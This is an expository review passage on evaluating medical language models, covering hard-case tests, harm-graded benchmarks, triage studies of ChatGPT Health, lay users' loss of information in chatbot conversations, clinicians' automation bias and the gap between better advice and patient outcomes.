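| Atypical presentation | "Woman, 78, diabetic. Tired and sick since this morning. No chest pain." | Missing a heart attack |

A single sentence can be difficult in both ways. Taira and colleagues take an example from the i2b2 smoking data, in which a patient uses no tobacco but "smoked 3 packs per day x 17 years". A system has to recognise that the patient is a former smoker and calculate the total of 51 pack-years (a pack-year is a pack a day for a year). American guidelines from 2018 recommended lung cancer screening only for people with at least 30 pack-years who either still smoked or had quit within the past 15 years. The note doesn't say when the patient quit, so no system could tell from it whether the patient qualified.

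Negation is one of the oldest problems in the field, and it still causes errors. *Reducing Annotation Costs Using Knowledge Distillation for Label‑Efficient Negation Detection* warns that clinicians can lose trust in alerts when up to 40% of the highlighted terms are false positives. In *Evaluating large language models for evidence-based clinical question answering*, the LLM GPT-4o-mini answered 56.3% of questions about written guidelines correctly, but only 31.6% of those whose right answer was "no". One source text stated that dry needling "provides no added benefit" for chronic neck pain, and the model still answered that it did. (GPT-4o-mini is a small, old model, so newer ones may well do better.)

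Merging classes can remove the distinctions between hedged findings from a test. *Data-Efficient Language Model for Assessing Pulmonary Embolism Diagnostic Certainty From Radiology Reports* used 173 scan reports about possible blood clots in the lung. Few called a clot probable or improbable, so the study merged the two groups into one class. A system could then score perfectly without distinguishing a patient who probably has a clot from one who probably doesn't.

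### Population-centred and patient-centred tasks

How much these failures matter depends on the task. Taira and colleagues distinguish work that serves a population from work that serves one patient. Finding candidates for a clinical trial is population-centred. If a trial needs 200 patients and thousands might qualify, it will still fill its places when a system misses people whose notes use rare wording. A tumour board, the meeting where specialists plan a cancer patient's treatment, is patient-centred. A blatant error there could harm the patient and put clinicians off using the system.

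Trial recruitment can tolerate some errors, but Taira and colleagues note an exception for searches for patients with rare conditions, where the user wants the unusual cases. The patients a system misses should also resemble those it finds. Some admission notes include the patient's own account in everyday or foreign words. If a system mostly misses those patients, the trial will fill up without them, and its results may not apply to them.

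### Tests built from difficult cases

*Beyond Accuracy* (2020) adapted behavioural testing from software engineering to NLP. The tester lists the capabilities that a task needs, such as handling negation, and writes small tests for each one without looking at how the system works inside. The tests are of three types:

- A minimum functionality test is a simple case with a known answer. A system that looks for lung nodules mustn't flag "no evidence of a nodule".
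- An invariance test makes a change that shouldn't affect the output, such as replacing the hospital's name.
- A directional test makes a change whose effect is predictable. Adding "the nodule has doubled in size since March" shouldn't make the follow-up less urgent.

In a user study, NLP practitioners who had the CheckList tool found almost three times as many bugs as those who didn't. *Not another Negation Benchmark* (2022) points out that test suites can also over-sample rare wordings. That makes weaknesses easier to find, but it means the pass rate doesn't estimate how often the system will fail in practice.

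Choudhury and Saha (2026), in *SDoH-Aware Narrative Anchoring Bias in Medical LLMs for Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support*, ran an invariance test on 300 medical questions, each written in three patient voices. Their best model got 56% of the 900 answers right, but it answered all three versions correctly for only 40% of the questions. For another 32%, it got one or two of the three versions right. Telling it to ignore writing style made no significant difference. These were small open models, so the figures don't describe current products, and no physician checked that the three versions were medically equivalent. But the scoring rule, which counts a question as correct only if every version is answered correctly, would suit any patient-facing system, because how a patient describes a problem shouldn't change the right answer.

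Another method alters an exam question so that a familiar answer no longer works. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) sampled 100 questions from MedQA, a benchmark based on the US medical licensing exam, and replaced each correct option with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was the right choice in 68 of them. All six models did worse on these altered questions than on the originals. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 92.6% to 83.8%, and Llama-3.3-70B's from 80.9% to 42.6%.

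Bedi and colleagues interpret the drop as a sign that LLMs rely on familiar patterns more than on reasoning. The two models designed for step-by-step reasoning lost the least, which fits that interpretation. But some of the drop may come from a bias against picking "none of the other answers", and that bias matters little when a doctor types an open question.

Testers can also leave the question intact and add misleading context. *Medical large language models are easily distracted* (2025) found that irrelevant statements lowered LLMs' accuracy on medical questions. Passages from a respected textbook also lowered accuracy for most of the models tested, even though developers often add such passages to improve answers. An LLM wrote the distracting statements, so they may differ from the clutter in real notes. *EXCISE* (2026) tries to fix the problem by removing distracting sentences. That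 could be risky if a sentence only looks irrelevant, such as a breathless patient's remark about a long flight, which raises the risk of a blood clot.

### Item response theory

All these methods depend on somebody deciding in advance what is difficult. Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, estimates difficulty from the answers themselves. It uses the full table of which systems got which questions right, and the common two-parameter version has this formula:

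P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

Here θ is the system's ability and *b* is the question's difficulty, which is the ability needed for a 50% chance of answering correctly. The discrimination, *a*, is how sharply the question separates strong systems from weak ones. Take a system with an ability of 1. If *a* is 2, its chance of answering correctly is 88% on a question of difficulty 0 and 2% on a question of difficulty 3. If *a* is 0.5, the chances are 62% and 27%, so its answers are much weaker evidence of its ability.

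In *Measuring Competency, Not Performance*, Luo, Wu and colleagues (2025) gave 71 LLMs 1,100 exam questions on 11 topics. The researchers removed questions that didn't seem to measure the same ability as the rest of their topic, which left 645. GPT-5 ranked first overall but got only 65.8% of the hardest questions right. Rankings based on item response theory agreed with other medical benchmarks slightly better than rankings based on plain accuracy did. Agreement was closer on four of the six benchmarks with a statistically significant correlation and equal on the other two, but none of the individual differences was significant. The method may therefore be more useful for finding hard questions than for reordering a leaderboard.

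A question is hard in this sense if most LLMs get it wrong, but a mistake on it wouldn't necessarily be dangerous. A question with a misprinted answer key can also look very hard, although its low discrimination should reveal the problem. Even the hardest questions in an exam may no longer be hard enough to separate strong models. In *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models*, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly answered 98.4% of the easy questions in the Japanese medical exam and 93.2% of the difficult ones, and the overall scores of four leading models didn't differ significantly.

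### Grading errors by severity

An exam scores all wrong answers alike, even though some would be more dangerous to patients than others. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark that grades errors by the harm they could do. Its 100 cases come from primary care doctors' written requests for advice from specialists at Stanford.

1. The team listed the actions a doctor might take in each case, such as ordering a test or starting a drug. There were 4,249 in total.
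2. Three physicians independently rated every action from 1 to 9. A rating of 7 or more means that the doctor should do it, and 3 or less means that the doctor shouldn't.
3. Ratings closer to either end of the scale mean greater harm if the advice is wrong. An error counted as severe only if all three physicians rated it so.
4. An LLM matched each system's advice to the list. It agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another.

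The main analysis covered 20 recent LLMs and four clinical tools that search medical sources before answering. Following a system's advice exactly could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. The four clinical tools had the lowest error rates. In more than 80% of the severe errors, the system left out something the patient needed. A benchmark that only measures false statements would miss these omissions.

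Specialists also chose ten changes to each case that shouldn't affect the advice, such as extra medical history. All the models did worse on these 1,000 variants.

These figures measure potential harm, since no patient received the advice. The grading was also strict, often counting an action as missing if the system had implied it without stating it. Many of the omissions were about counselling or follow-up. A doctor might fill such gaps without thinking.

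*IatroBench* (2026), which scored six models under a plan registered in advance, also found more harm from omissions than from bad advice. Mean omission scores ranged from 0.79 to 2.28, while four of the models scored below 0.5 for harmful advice. Claude Opus was both the grader and one of the models tested, and it had the lowest omission score. This dual role is a reason for caution about the ranking, but it is less likely to explain why omissions outweighed bad advice in all six models.

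### ChatGPT Health and four emergencies

In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which gives health guidance directly to the public. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested whether it recommends care urgently enough. They wrote 30 scenarios, each with and without findings such as laboratory results, and made 16 versions of each of the 60 vignettes. The versions varied the patient's race and sex, obstacles to getting care, and whether family or friends had played down the symptoms.

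Half of the vignettes had a single correct level of urgency. ChatGPT Health got about two-thirds of its 480 answers to these right, but its errors were concentrated in the least and most urgent cases. It answered correctly 93% of the time for semi-urgent cases, 35% for non-urgent cases and 48% for emergencies. In 33 of its 64 answers about emergencies, it recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to an emergency department.

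Those 64 answers came from only four vignettes, each about either an asthma attack or diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 failures. In a supplementary test of textbook emergencies such as stroke, all 128 answers were urgent enough. So the 52% failure rate is reason for concern about two conditions in which the danger depends on how the illness develops, but it isn't an estimate for emergencies in general.

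Some of the comparisons worked as invariance tests. One vignette described a patient with suicidal thoughts. A crisis-support banner appeared in all 16 answers when the message contained only symptoms and history, but in none when it also included normal laboratory results, although the risk was the same.

Misleading context had a smaller effect. Among vignettes with two acceptable levels of urgency, the recommendation shifted in 13.3% of answers when family or friends had minimised the symptoms and in 3.3% when they hadn't. Of the 32 answers that shifted after such a comment, 30 were still within the acceptable range.

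In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave six leading LLMs the same four emergency vignettes. With the original format, in which the models had to pick one of four letters and couldn't ask questions, 17% of answers weren't urgent enough. When the team rewrote the vignettes as ordinary patient messages and let the models reply in their own words, the rate was 50%. When the models had to answer the same messages with a letter, it was 21%. In all of the free-text "failures", the models advised seeing a doctor the same day, which the graders put in the 24-to-48-hour category. The physician who audited the grading also disagreed that the asthma case had to go to the emergency department.

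These results don't rule out a problem with ChatGPT Health, which Fraile Navarro and colleagues couldn't test. Performance on the asthma vignette without test results was also poor in every format. Their design can't fully separate a change in the advice from a change in how graders scored it. But if the rate can change from 17% to 50% with the format, neither number is a good estimate of what happens to patients. A better test would include many more emergencies and let the system ask questions.

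### Are difficult cases unrepresentative?

A developer could object that tests designed to make a system fail don't represent ordinary practice, which is a good reason to keep such cases out of the overall score. An evaluator can lower that score by almost any amount by choosing how many negation puzzles to add, and the result won't describe how the system performs in any real hospital.

The solution is to report hard cases separately, then weight the failures by how often these cases occur and how much harm the failures do. Suppose a failure on a hard case does *h* times as much harm as one on an easy case. In the invented test at the start of this section, total harm is 19 + 30*h* for system C and 38 + 11*h* for system D, so D is better whenever *h* is more than 1. At a clinic where only 1% of cases are hard, the totals per 1,000 cases are 19.8 + 6*h* for C and 39.6 + 2.2*h* for D, so D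 is better only if *h* is more than about 5. A clinic could reasonably choose C, but it needs the separate failure rates to decide.

*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tests models on questions about breathing problems and reports the results for high-risk cases separately. ChatGPT-5.5's advice wasn't urgent enough in 4.7% of all 150 answers and 8% of the 50 high-risk ones. The figures for Grok 4.1 were 13.3% and 22%. The high-risk figures are imprecise, because ChatGPT-5.5's 4 failures in 50 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 19%.

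Clinicians also need to check altered cases. Bedi and colleagues kept only 68 of their 100 questions, and Fraile Navarro and colleagues replaced 8 of their 60 rewritten messages because a physician judged that the urgency or content had changed. Without these checks, an evaluator could mark a correct answer as a failure.

### Abstaining, asking and referring

A system that can't answer a hard case safely should hold back, ask for more information or pass the case to a person. Current LLMs often do none of these in tests. *CLEAR* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) replaced the right answer in medical multiple-choice questions with an option to abstain. All 17 models were worse at abstaining than they had been at finding the right answer. On difficult published cases with three wrong options, GPT-5.2 chose "None of the above" about half the time. It abstained in only 25% of cases when the option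 read "I don't know" and in 20% when it read "I need assistance".

Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, had an LLM remove key facts from medical questions. This changed models' uncertainty much less than adding an option to abstain did. That is worrying for clinical use, where missing facts should be the reason to abstain.

A hospital can't rely on a model's stated confidence either. In *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs*, the correlation between confidence and accuracy was at most 0.124, and Grok reported a confidence of 10 out of 10 for 69% of its answers. Training may help. In *Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis*, off-the-shelf models recognised diagnostic uncertainty with at most 5.7% accuracy, while specially trained ones reached 59% to 66%.

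Evaluators should count both the errors abstaining prevents and the work it creates. Suppose system C refers 100 of the 1,000 cases to clinicians, including 24 of the 30 hard cases it would have got wrong. Clinicians then have 100 cases to read, and 6 errors on hard cases remain. Referring 100 cases at random would have caught only about 3 of the 30 errors.

The right response also depends on what makes the case difficult. The system should ask the person who wrote the note about an ambiguous abbreviation, recommend referral to a specialist for a suspected rare disease, and ask for any missing information. In the study by Fraile Navarro and colleagues, 37% of free-text answers included a question to the patient, but the test ended before anyone could reply. They recommend scripting the patient's answers so that the evaluator can score the advice that follows.

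In an emergency, waiting for an answer can be dangerous. For the patient with possible ketoacidosis and no test results, the LLMs typically advised checking glucose and ketones immediately, being seen that day, and going to the emergency department if the levels were high or the patient couldn't check them. This advice helps the patient get the missing results and explains what to do without them. Declining to answer would leave the patient with no advice, and doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of the NOHARM cases, more than following any of the systems tested.

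## What happens to a high score when people use the system?

A system with a high score can perform much worse when people use it, because they leave out facts it needs and don't always act on its good advice. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) provide the fullest evidence about patients in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. They asked 1,298 UK adults to imagine themselves in a medical scenario, then decide what might be wrong and where to go for help.

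### Ten scenarios, with and without an LLM

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about conditions such as gallstones, pneumonia and the common cold, and revised them until all three agreed on the best of five options: self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, an accident and emergency department, or an ambulance. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions that each scenario could describe. The scenarios also included irrelevant details, so participants had to work out which ones mattered.

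The team randomly assigned participants to one of three LLMs (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group, who could use whatever they normally would at home. Most controls used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, usually the NHS site. Each participant completed up to two scenarios, which gave 600 responses per group.

The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the LLMs. On average, the LLMs alone named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same LLMs named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in less than 44.2%. They chose a course of action about as well as the controls did, but they were worse at naming conditions. The odds of naming a relevant one were 1.76 times as high in the control group. (If a third of LLM users named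 one, that ratio would put the controls at about 47%.)

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% | n/a |
| LLM mentions one in conversation with a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% | n/a |
| Relevant conditions in a user's final answer, average (95% confidence interval) | 0.42–0.54 | 0.39–0.50 | 0.34–0.43 | 0.55–0.67 |
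| LLM alone chooses the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% | n/a |

The 60-point drop is in naming conditions, the less important of the two tasks. A person with a sudden, terrible headache can go to hospital without knowing the words "subarachnoid haemorrhage". The LLMs were already mediocre at choosing a course of action, and the drop there was about 12 points. For Llama 3, that drop wasn't statistically significant. So comparing 95% with 34% probably exaggerates the practical loss. But LLM users still chose no better than people with a search engine, and most people in the study chose wrongly, more often underestimating the urgency than overestimating it.

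GPT-4o users were nevertheless more likely than the controls to say they would recommend LLMs to friends and family for medical purposes, so a satisfaction survey would not have revealed the problem.

### Information lost in both directions

The LLMs mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, so some of the loss happened before users had any good advice to follow. Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts closely to find out why. In 16 of them, the user's first message contained only part of the necessary information, and in 7 of these the user mentioned more symptoms later. One user given the gallstones scenario never told the LLM where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

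Several users asked narrow questions, such as whether the symptoms could be related to stress, which limited what the LLM was likely to discuss. Another user seemed to hold back information in order to check the LLM's suggestions against it.

The LLMs also made mistakes of their own. One focused too much on a passing mention of Saudi Arabia. Another recommended a partial American phone number and the Australian emergency number in the same conversation. Two users told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. It told the first to lie down in a dark room and the second to seek emergency care. Only the second user had said that the headache came on suddenly, which is an important sign of a bleed, though Bean and colleagues present the different answers as inconsistency. The advice to the first user was still dangerous, since a stiff neck with a severe headache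 can also mean meningitis.

More information was lost between the LLMs' suggestions and the users' final answers. The LLMs suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Users listed an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, of which 38.7% were relevant. Users therefore did only slightly better than someone choosing from the LLMs' suggestions at random. If they had been good at picking out the best suggestions, the second percentage would have been much higher than the first.

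These participants weren't ill, and each received £2.25 for taking part. A person in real pain might describe it more fully or be too frightened to describe it well, so the study could either overstate or understate the loss.

### Why simulated patients didn't predict the result

Because recruiting people is slow, developers often have a second LLM play the patient. Bean and colleagues tried this in 300 conversations with GPT-4o as the patient. The simulated patients chose the right course of action 57.3% of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, considerably better than the human participants.

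The simulation barely showed which scenarios cause trouble. Had it done so, it could have been useful even if it was always too optimistic. When simulated users did 10 points better on one scenario than on another, real users typically did only 2 to 3 points better at choosing a course of action, with wide uncertainty. For naming conditions, the simulated scores had no relationship with the real ones.

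The likely reason is that the simulated patients were too much alike. In 26 of the 30 combinations of LLM and scenario, the ten simulated patients either all chose the right course of action or all chose a wrong one. They were all copies of one LLM with the same instructions, which included describing the symptoms in lay language and inventing nothing. Human users differ in what they notice, what they think is worth typing and how much they trust a computer.

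Scores on exam questions were also a poor guide to how well users did. The researchers selected 236 questions from MedQA, the licensing-exam benchmark, that mentioned the same conditions as the scenarios. In several cases an LLM scored above 80% on the questions while its users scored below 20% on the matching scenario.

### Dividing up the gap

Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, reanalysed the study to find out where the 61 points between 95% and 34% went. They started from the benchmark and made the test more realistic one step at a time:

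| Test | Relevant condition named | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors write the prompt, and the LLM answers once | 95% | |
| Patients write the prompt, and the LLM answers once | 83% | 12 points |
| Patients and the LLM have a conversation | 64% | 19 points |
| Patients give the final answer | 34% | 30 points |

Raman and colleagues attribute the first 31 points to "task assumptions" about how well a benchmark's conversations match real ones, and the other 30 to "outcome assumptions" about what people do after the conversation. They conclude that better benchmarks could close about half the gap by addressing the task assumptions, but that only a study with people can test the outcome assumptions.

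The transcripts give some support for the 64% figure. Across the three LLMs, a relevant condition came up in an average of 69% of conversations.

The size of each step depends on the order, as Raman and colleagues acknowledge. If they had introduced conversation first, with doctors still describing the case, and the score had fallen only to 90%, conversation would account for 5 points and the patients' own wording for 26. They point out that the total would still be 31 points.

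But that total depends on counting the users' decisions last. Users gave a relevant condition about 53% as often as the LLM did in conversation (34/64). If they had also kept 53% of the LLM's right answers to doctors' prompts, their decisions would have cut the score from 95% to about 50%, and the patients' wording and the conversation would have cut it further to 34%. In this order, users' decisions account for about 45 of the 61 points, and a better benchmark could close only about a quarter of the gap.

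The last 30 points are also a residual, calculated by subtracting the other steps rather than measured directly. They include people who rejected a correct suggestion, but also people who took the advice and didn't write down the name of the condition. Some users may have missed the right condition because the LLM listed it among wrong ones. That is at least partly a fault in how the LLM writes, and a benchmark could test for it by checking whether the most important possibility comes first. So benchmarks may be able to do more or less than "about half" suggests.

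Raman and colleagues use the figures to argue for documenting each benchmark's assumptions and testing these in stages. They offer the figures as an illustration and don't expect them to hold elsewhere. The breakdown is still useful to a developer, because a system that gets too little information from its users needs different changes from one whose users ignore its output.

### Clinicians who trust the system too much or too little

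Clinicians know which symptoms matter, so they should lose less information when they describe a case. They still have to decide whether to believe the answer. One possible error is automation bias, which *Augmentation or erosion* defines as the tendency to accept automated recommendations while disregarding contradictory information. Researchers first described it in aviation. The opposite error, called under-reliance or algorithm aversion, is rejecting good advice without a good reason.

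A simple formula shows how the two errors combine:

Accuracy with advice = *r* × *f* + (1 − *r*) × *o*

Here *r* is the share of cases in which the system is right, *f* is how often the clinician follows right advice, and *o* is how often the clinician replaces wrong advice with the correct answer. If a system is right in 80% of cases, a clinician who follows 90% of its right advice and corrects half of its wrong advice will be right in 82% of cases, slightly more often than the system alone. If the same clinician follows only 70% of the right advice, the figure falls to 66%, which is worse than the 80% the clinician would get by always following the system.

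Automation bias can be very strong. *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The suggestions didn't come from a real AI product or an LLM, so the experiment measures how radiologists respond to advice they think is automated.

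*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial from 2025, tested the same problem with an LLM. The 44 participants were physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had six written cases to diagnose and could choose whether to consult GPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. This group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the group with unaltered advice, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment.

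If the errors did no harm in the other three cases, the loss in the affected cases was about 28 points. But an LLM that is wrong half the time would be very bad. With errors in 10% of cases, the same effect would mean a loss of about 3 points overall, and a hospital would have to weigh that against whatever the LLM adds in the other 90%. The trial doesn't allow that comparison because it had no group working without an LLM. There is also some evidence that doctors don't copy LLMs wholesale in practice. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in working clinics, doctors' notes showed no sign that they had adopted the chatbot's assessments directly.

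An earlier trial is the best-known evidence that clinicians can fail to benefit from good advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly gave some of 50 physicians access to an LLM alongside their usual resources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that physicians with the LLM had a median score of 76%, those without it had 74%, and the LLM alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. Some physicians with the LLM may have rejected correct suggestions, and others may have asked questions that didn't bring out its best answer, which would be a milder form of the patients' problem.

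### Randomised studies with and without an LLM

More recent studies have found anything from no improvement in accuracy to a very large one. The German and Norwegian ALLIANCE trial, at the low end, tested Prof. Valmed, a diagnostic product approved for sale in Europe. The trial's registration, Philipps University Marburg's *Evaluation of a Retrieval Augmented Large Language Model as a Diagnostic Copilot*, describes an LLM that retrieves reference material before it answers.

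In a trial reported in MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease* (2026), 82 physicians, about a quarter of them rheumatologists, each diagnosed three published cases of rheumatic disease. Physicians who used the AI product Prof. Valmed got the diagnosis right 33.3% of the time, and those without it 35.0%. Prof. Valmed by itself also scored 33.3%, so always following its answer wouldn't have improved their accuracy. It did cut the average time per case from 206 seconds to 94. In the assisted group, accuracy rose from 22% before using the product to 33% afterwards, while average confidence rose more, from 39% to 57%. The researchers found substantial over-reliance and little under-reliance. But with only three cases, all of them uncommon diseases, the trial provides little evidence about more ordinary diagnoses.

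Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, found that the format of the advice can matter. They gave 20 published cases with scans to 101 American radiologists, who worked either without an LLM or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4:

- A single diagnosis with little or no explanation raised accuracy by 5.0 points, which could have been chance.
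- A list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications raised it by 2.5 points, which could also have been chance.
- Step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis raised it by 12.2 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 19.2.

The step-by-step group also had better advice. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases in that format, against 75% for the single diagnosis and 65% for the first diagnosis on the list. The step-by-step group was still ahead after a statistical adjustment for this difference. But when Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases in which GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format, they found no significant effect from step-by-step reasoning. They attribute this to the check removing the cases where the LLM's help made the most difference. That may be true, but the advantage of the format itself remains uncertain.

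The list of five diagnoses seemed to mislead the radiologists most. When both its first diagnosis and the justification were wrong, 80.0% of the radiologists' answers matched that diagnosis, compared with about 30% for the other two formats.

A matching answer doesn't prove that the clinician followed the advice, because a hard case can lead a doctor and an LLM to the same mistake independently. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) checked for this in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An LLM-based assistant showed its suggestions on screen in some consultations and produced them out of the doctor's sight in the others. When its main suggestion was wrong, doctors who had seen it gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time, compared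 with 38.8% for doctors who hadn't. Automation bias therefore explains at most about 17 points of the 55.8%, and even that difference could have been chance.

The assistant raised the share of consultations in which one of the doctor's three diagnoses was correct from 62.3% to 74.6%. The doctors without it weren't allowed even a search engine, so the gain over normal practice is probably smaller. (The authors' affiliations include Medsys AI, which makes the assistant.)

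The largest gain was among medical students. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues randomised 68 students to work with or without an LLM. Those with it chose the correct diagnosis 77.5% of the time, against 32.4% for those without. For one rare disease of the blood vessels, the figures were 85.3% and zero. The assisted students also did better than the LLM alone, so they can't just have copied its answers. They took longer, at 505 seconds per case against 287.

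ALLIANCE also concerned rheumatology, so the specialty can't explain the difference between these results. Students have more to gain than qualified doctors, and an LLM that is right in only a third of cases can't help anyone much. Spending more time with the LLM may also have helped the students question its answers.

Doctors with an LLM don't reliably do better than the LLM alone. *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial with 70 clinicians, tested ways for them to collaborate with an LLM on a diagnosis. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), clinicians did better with the LLM than with conventional resources, whether it gave the first or second opinion, but together they weren't clearly better than the LLM alone.

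### Has the gap narrowed since 2024?

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and their three LLMs are now several generations old. Newer models do well on similar tasks when they work alone. In early 2026, Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested six leading LLMs with the original prompts for the 60 ChatGPT Health vignettes, and the models gave an acceptable level of urgency 81.8% of the time. The scenarios were different, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the 56.3% from 2024, and no patients took part. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to score higher on benchmarks but were unsure whether users would benefit or the gap would just widen.

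There is better evidence that an improved interface can get more information out of people. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), a Google study, randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users to discuss their real symptoms with one of five versions of a chatbot. One version let the user lead the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do. The other four gathered more information before giving a final list of possible diagnoses, either by asking standard medical-history questions or by choosing their own. On average, these four were about 28% more accurate than the user-led version. Letting the chatbot choose its own questions worked about as well as giving it the standard ones.

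This evidence covers the part of the gap that comes from patients' wording and from conversation, but not what patients do with the answer. A case counted as correct if the right diagnosis was anywhere in the chatbot's list of five, but participants in Bean and colleagues' study had trouble choosing from a list of two or three. The accuracy figures also depend on the 1,228 participants (about 9%) who reported a diagnosis from a clinician. That group probably excludes people who stayed at home when they should have seen a doctor.

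Breda and colleagues also found that the chatbot's lists were more accurate than those of clinicians who read the same conversations, although the clinicians couldn't ask questions of their own.

In *Towards Better Health Conversations*, another Google team (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) built a chatbot that asks users for context. In a blinded comparison, users rated it more helpful and relevant than an ordinary chatbot. These ratings are weak evidence of better decisions, since users in the British study also liked GPT-4o, which hadn't helped them.

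It is less clear whether people have become better at acting on good advice. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review, reports that people intend to follow a chatbot's advice less often than a doctor's. The studies behind this finding mostly measured intentions rather than behavior.

Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the British study with 2026 models. The closest study is a Chinese trial with 6,360 laypeople, registered as *the diagnostic and triage capacity of laypeople large language model collaboration*. Its results don't seem to be public yet. Participants answer a question about diagnosis and urgency unaided, then answer it again with either DeepSeek or a search engine. Comparing the two answers should show how often good advice corrects a wrong answer and how often bad advice leads someone to change a right one. But the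 trial excludes people who answer "don't know", and anyone who finishes in under three minutes with the search engine or under six with DeepSeek. These rules leave out confused and hurried people, who also use chatbots and may benefit least from them.

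## Does better advice to clinicians improve patients' health?

Better advice can improve clinicians' notes and treatment plans, but it is still uncertain whether it makes patients healthier. In a randomised trial in Kenya, clinicians with an LLM checking their work recorded better diagnoses and plans, but treatment failed about as often for their patients as for other clinicians' patients.

The experiments with clinicians in the previous section mostly stopped at a diagnosis. A correct diagnosis helps only if it leads to a treatment that the patient takes and that works.

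### From output to outcome

For advice to improve someone's health, five things have to happen:

1. The system's output contains correct advice about this patient.
2. The clinician sees the advice in time and understands it.
3. The clinician changes the diagnosis or the treatment plan.
4. The patient receives the new treatment and takes it.
5. The new treatment changes the course of the illness.

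Some of the benefit of better advice is lost at each step between the advice and the patient's health. Suppose that 200 of a clinic's 1,000 patients would otherwise get a plan with a significant error. A system catches 160 of the errors (80%), clinicians act on half of those alerts, and three-quarters of those patients take the new treatment, which makes 60 patients. If 10% of them would have come to harm under the old plan, and the new treatment prevents half of that harm, the system protects 3 of the 1,000 patients. Raising its score from 80% to 90% would protect about one more patient in every 2,700. Persuading clinicians to act on three-quarters of the alerts instead would protect four times as many additional patients.

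Better advice to clinicians does not always improve patients' health. Most coughs and fevers get better whatever the clinic prescribes, so correcting a poor plan often makes no noticeable difference to the patient. Advice can also cause harm, for example when it leads a clinician to add a drug that has side effects.

Researchers measure effects on clinicians more often than effects on patients. Of the 11 studies in *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care*, a 2026 systematic review, eight reported effects on clinicians and five reported effects on patients. *Real-World Effectiveness of AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support in Primary Care* (Jain, Wu and Wang, 2026) describes the effects on clinical decisions and on patient outcomes as uncertain.

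### A proxy that misled doctors

When an outcome is rare or slow to appear, researchers often measure something easier in its place, called a proxy outcome. For instance, a physician's rating of a treatment plan can be a proxy for the patient's recovery. Proxies can be badly wrong, and a classic example comes from the treatment of heart attacks.

Survivors of a heart attack who have many extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly. In the 1980s doctors had drugs that suppressed the extra beats and so seemed likely to save lives, but nobody knew whether they did, as the *Preliminary report* (1989) of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial points out. The trial took patients whose extra beats the drugs could suppress and randomly assigned them to a drug or a placebo. According to NEJM Journal Watch (1991), 63 of the 755 patients on encainide or flecainide (8.3%) died over an average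 of 10 months, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%).

Extra heartbeats were a sign of danger and served as a proxy for patients' risk. The drugs suppressed the extra beats but more than doubled the death rate.

Better treatment plans are unlikely to be that misleading as a proxy for better health. Still, doctors can rely on a proxy only once trials have shown that changing it also changes the outcome. Trials have shown, for example, that lowering blood pressure reduces strokes. Research on LLM advice is only beginning to provide such evidence.

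### Fewer errors in the records of 15 Nairobi clinics

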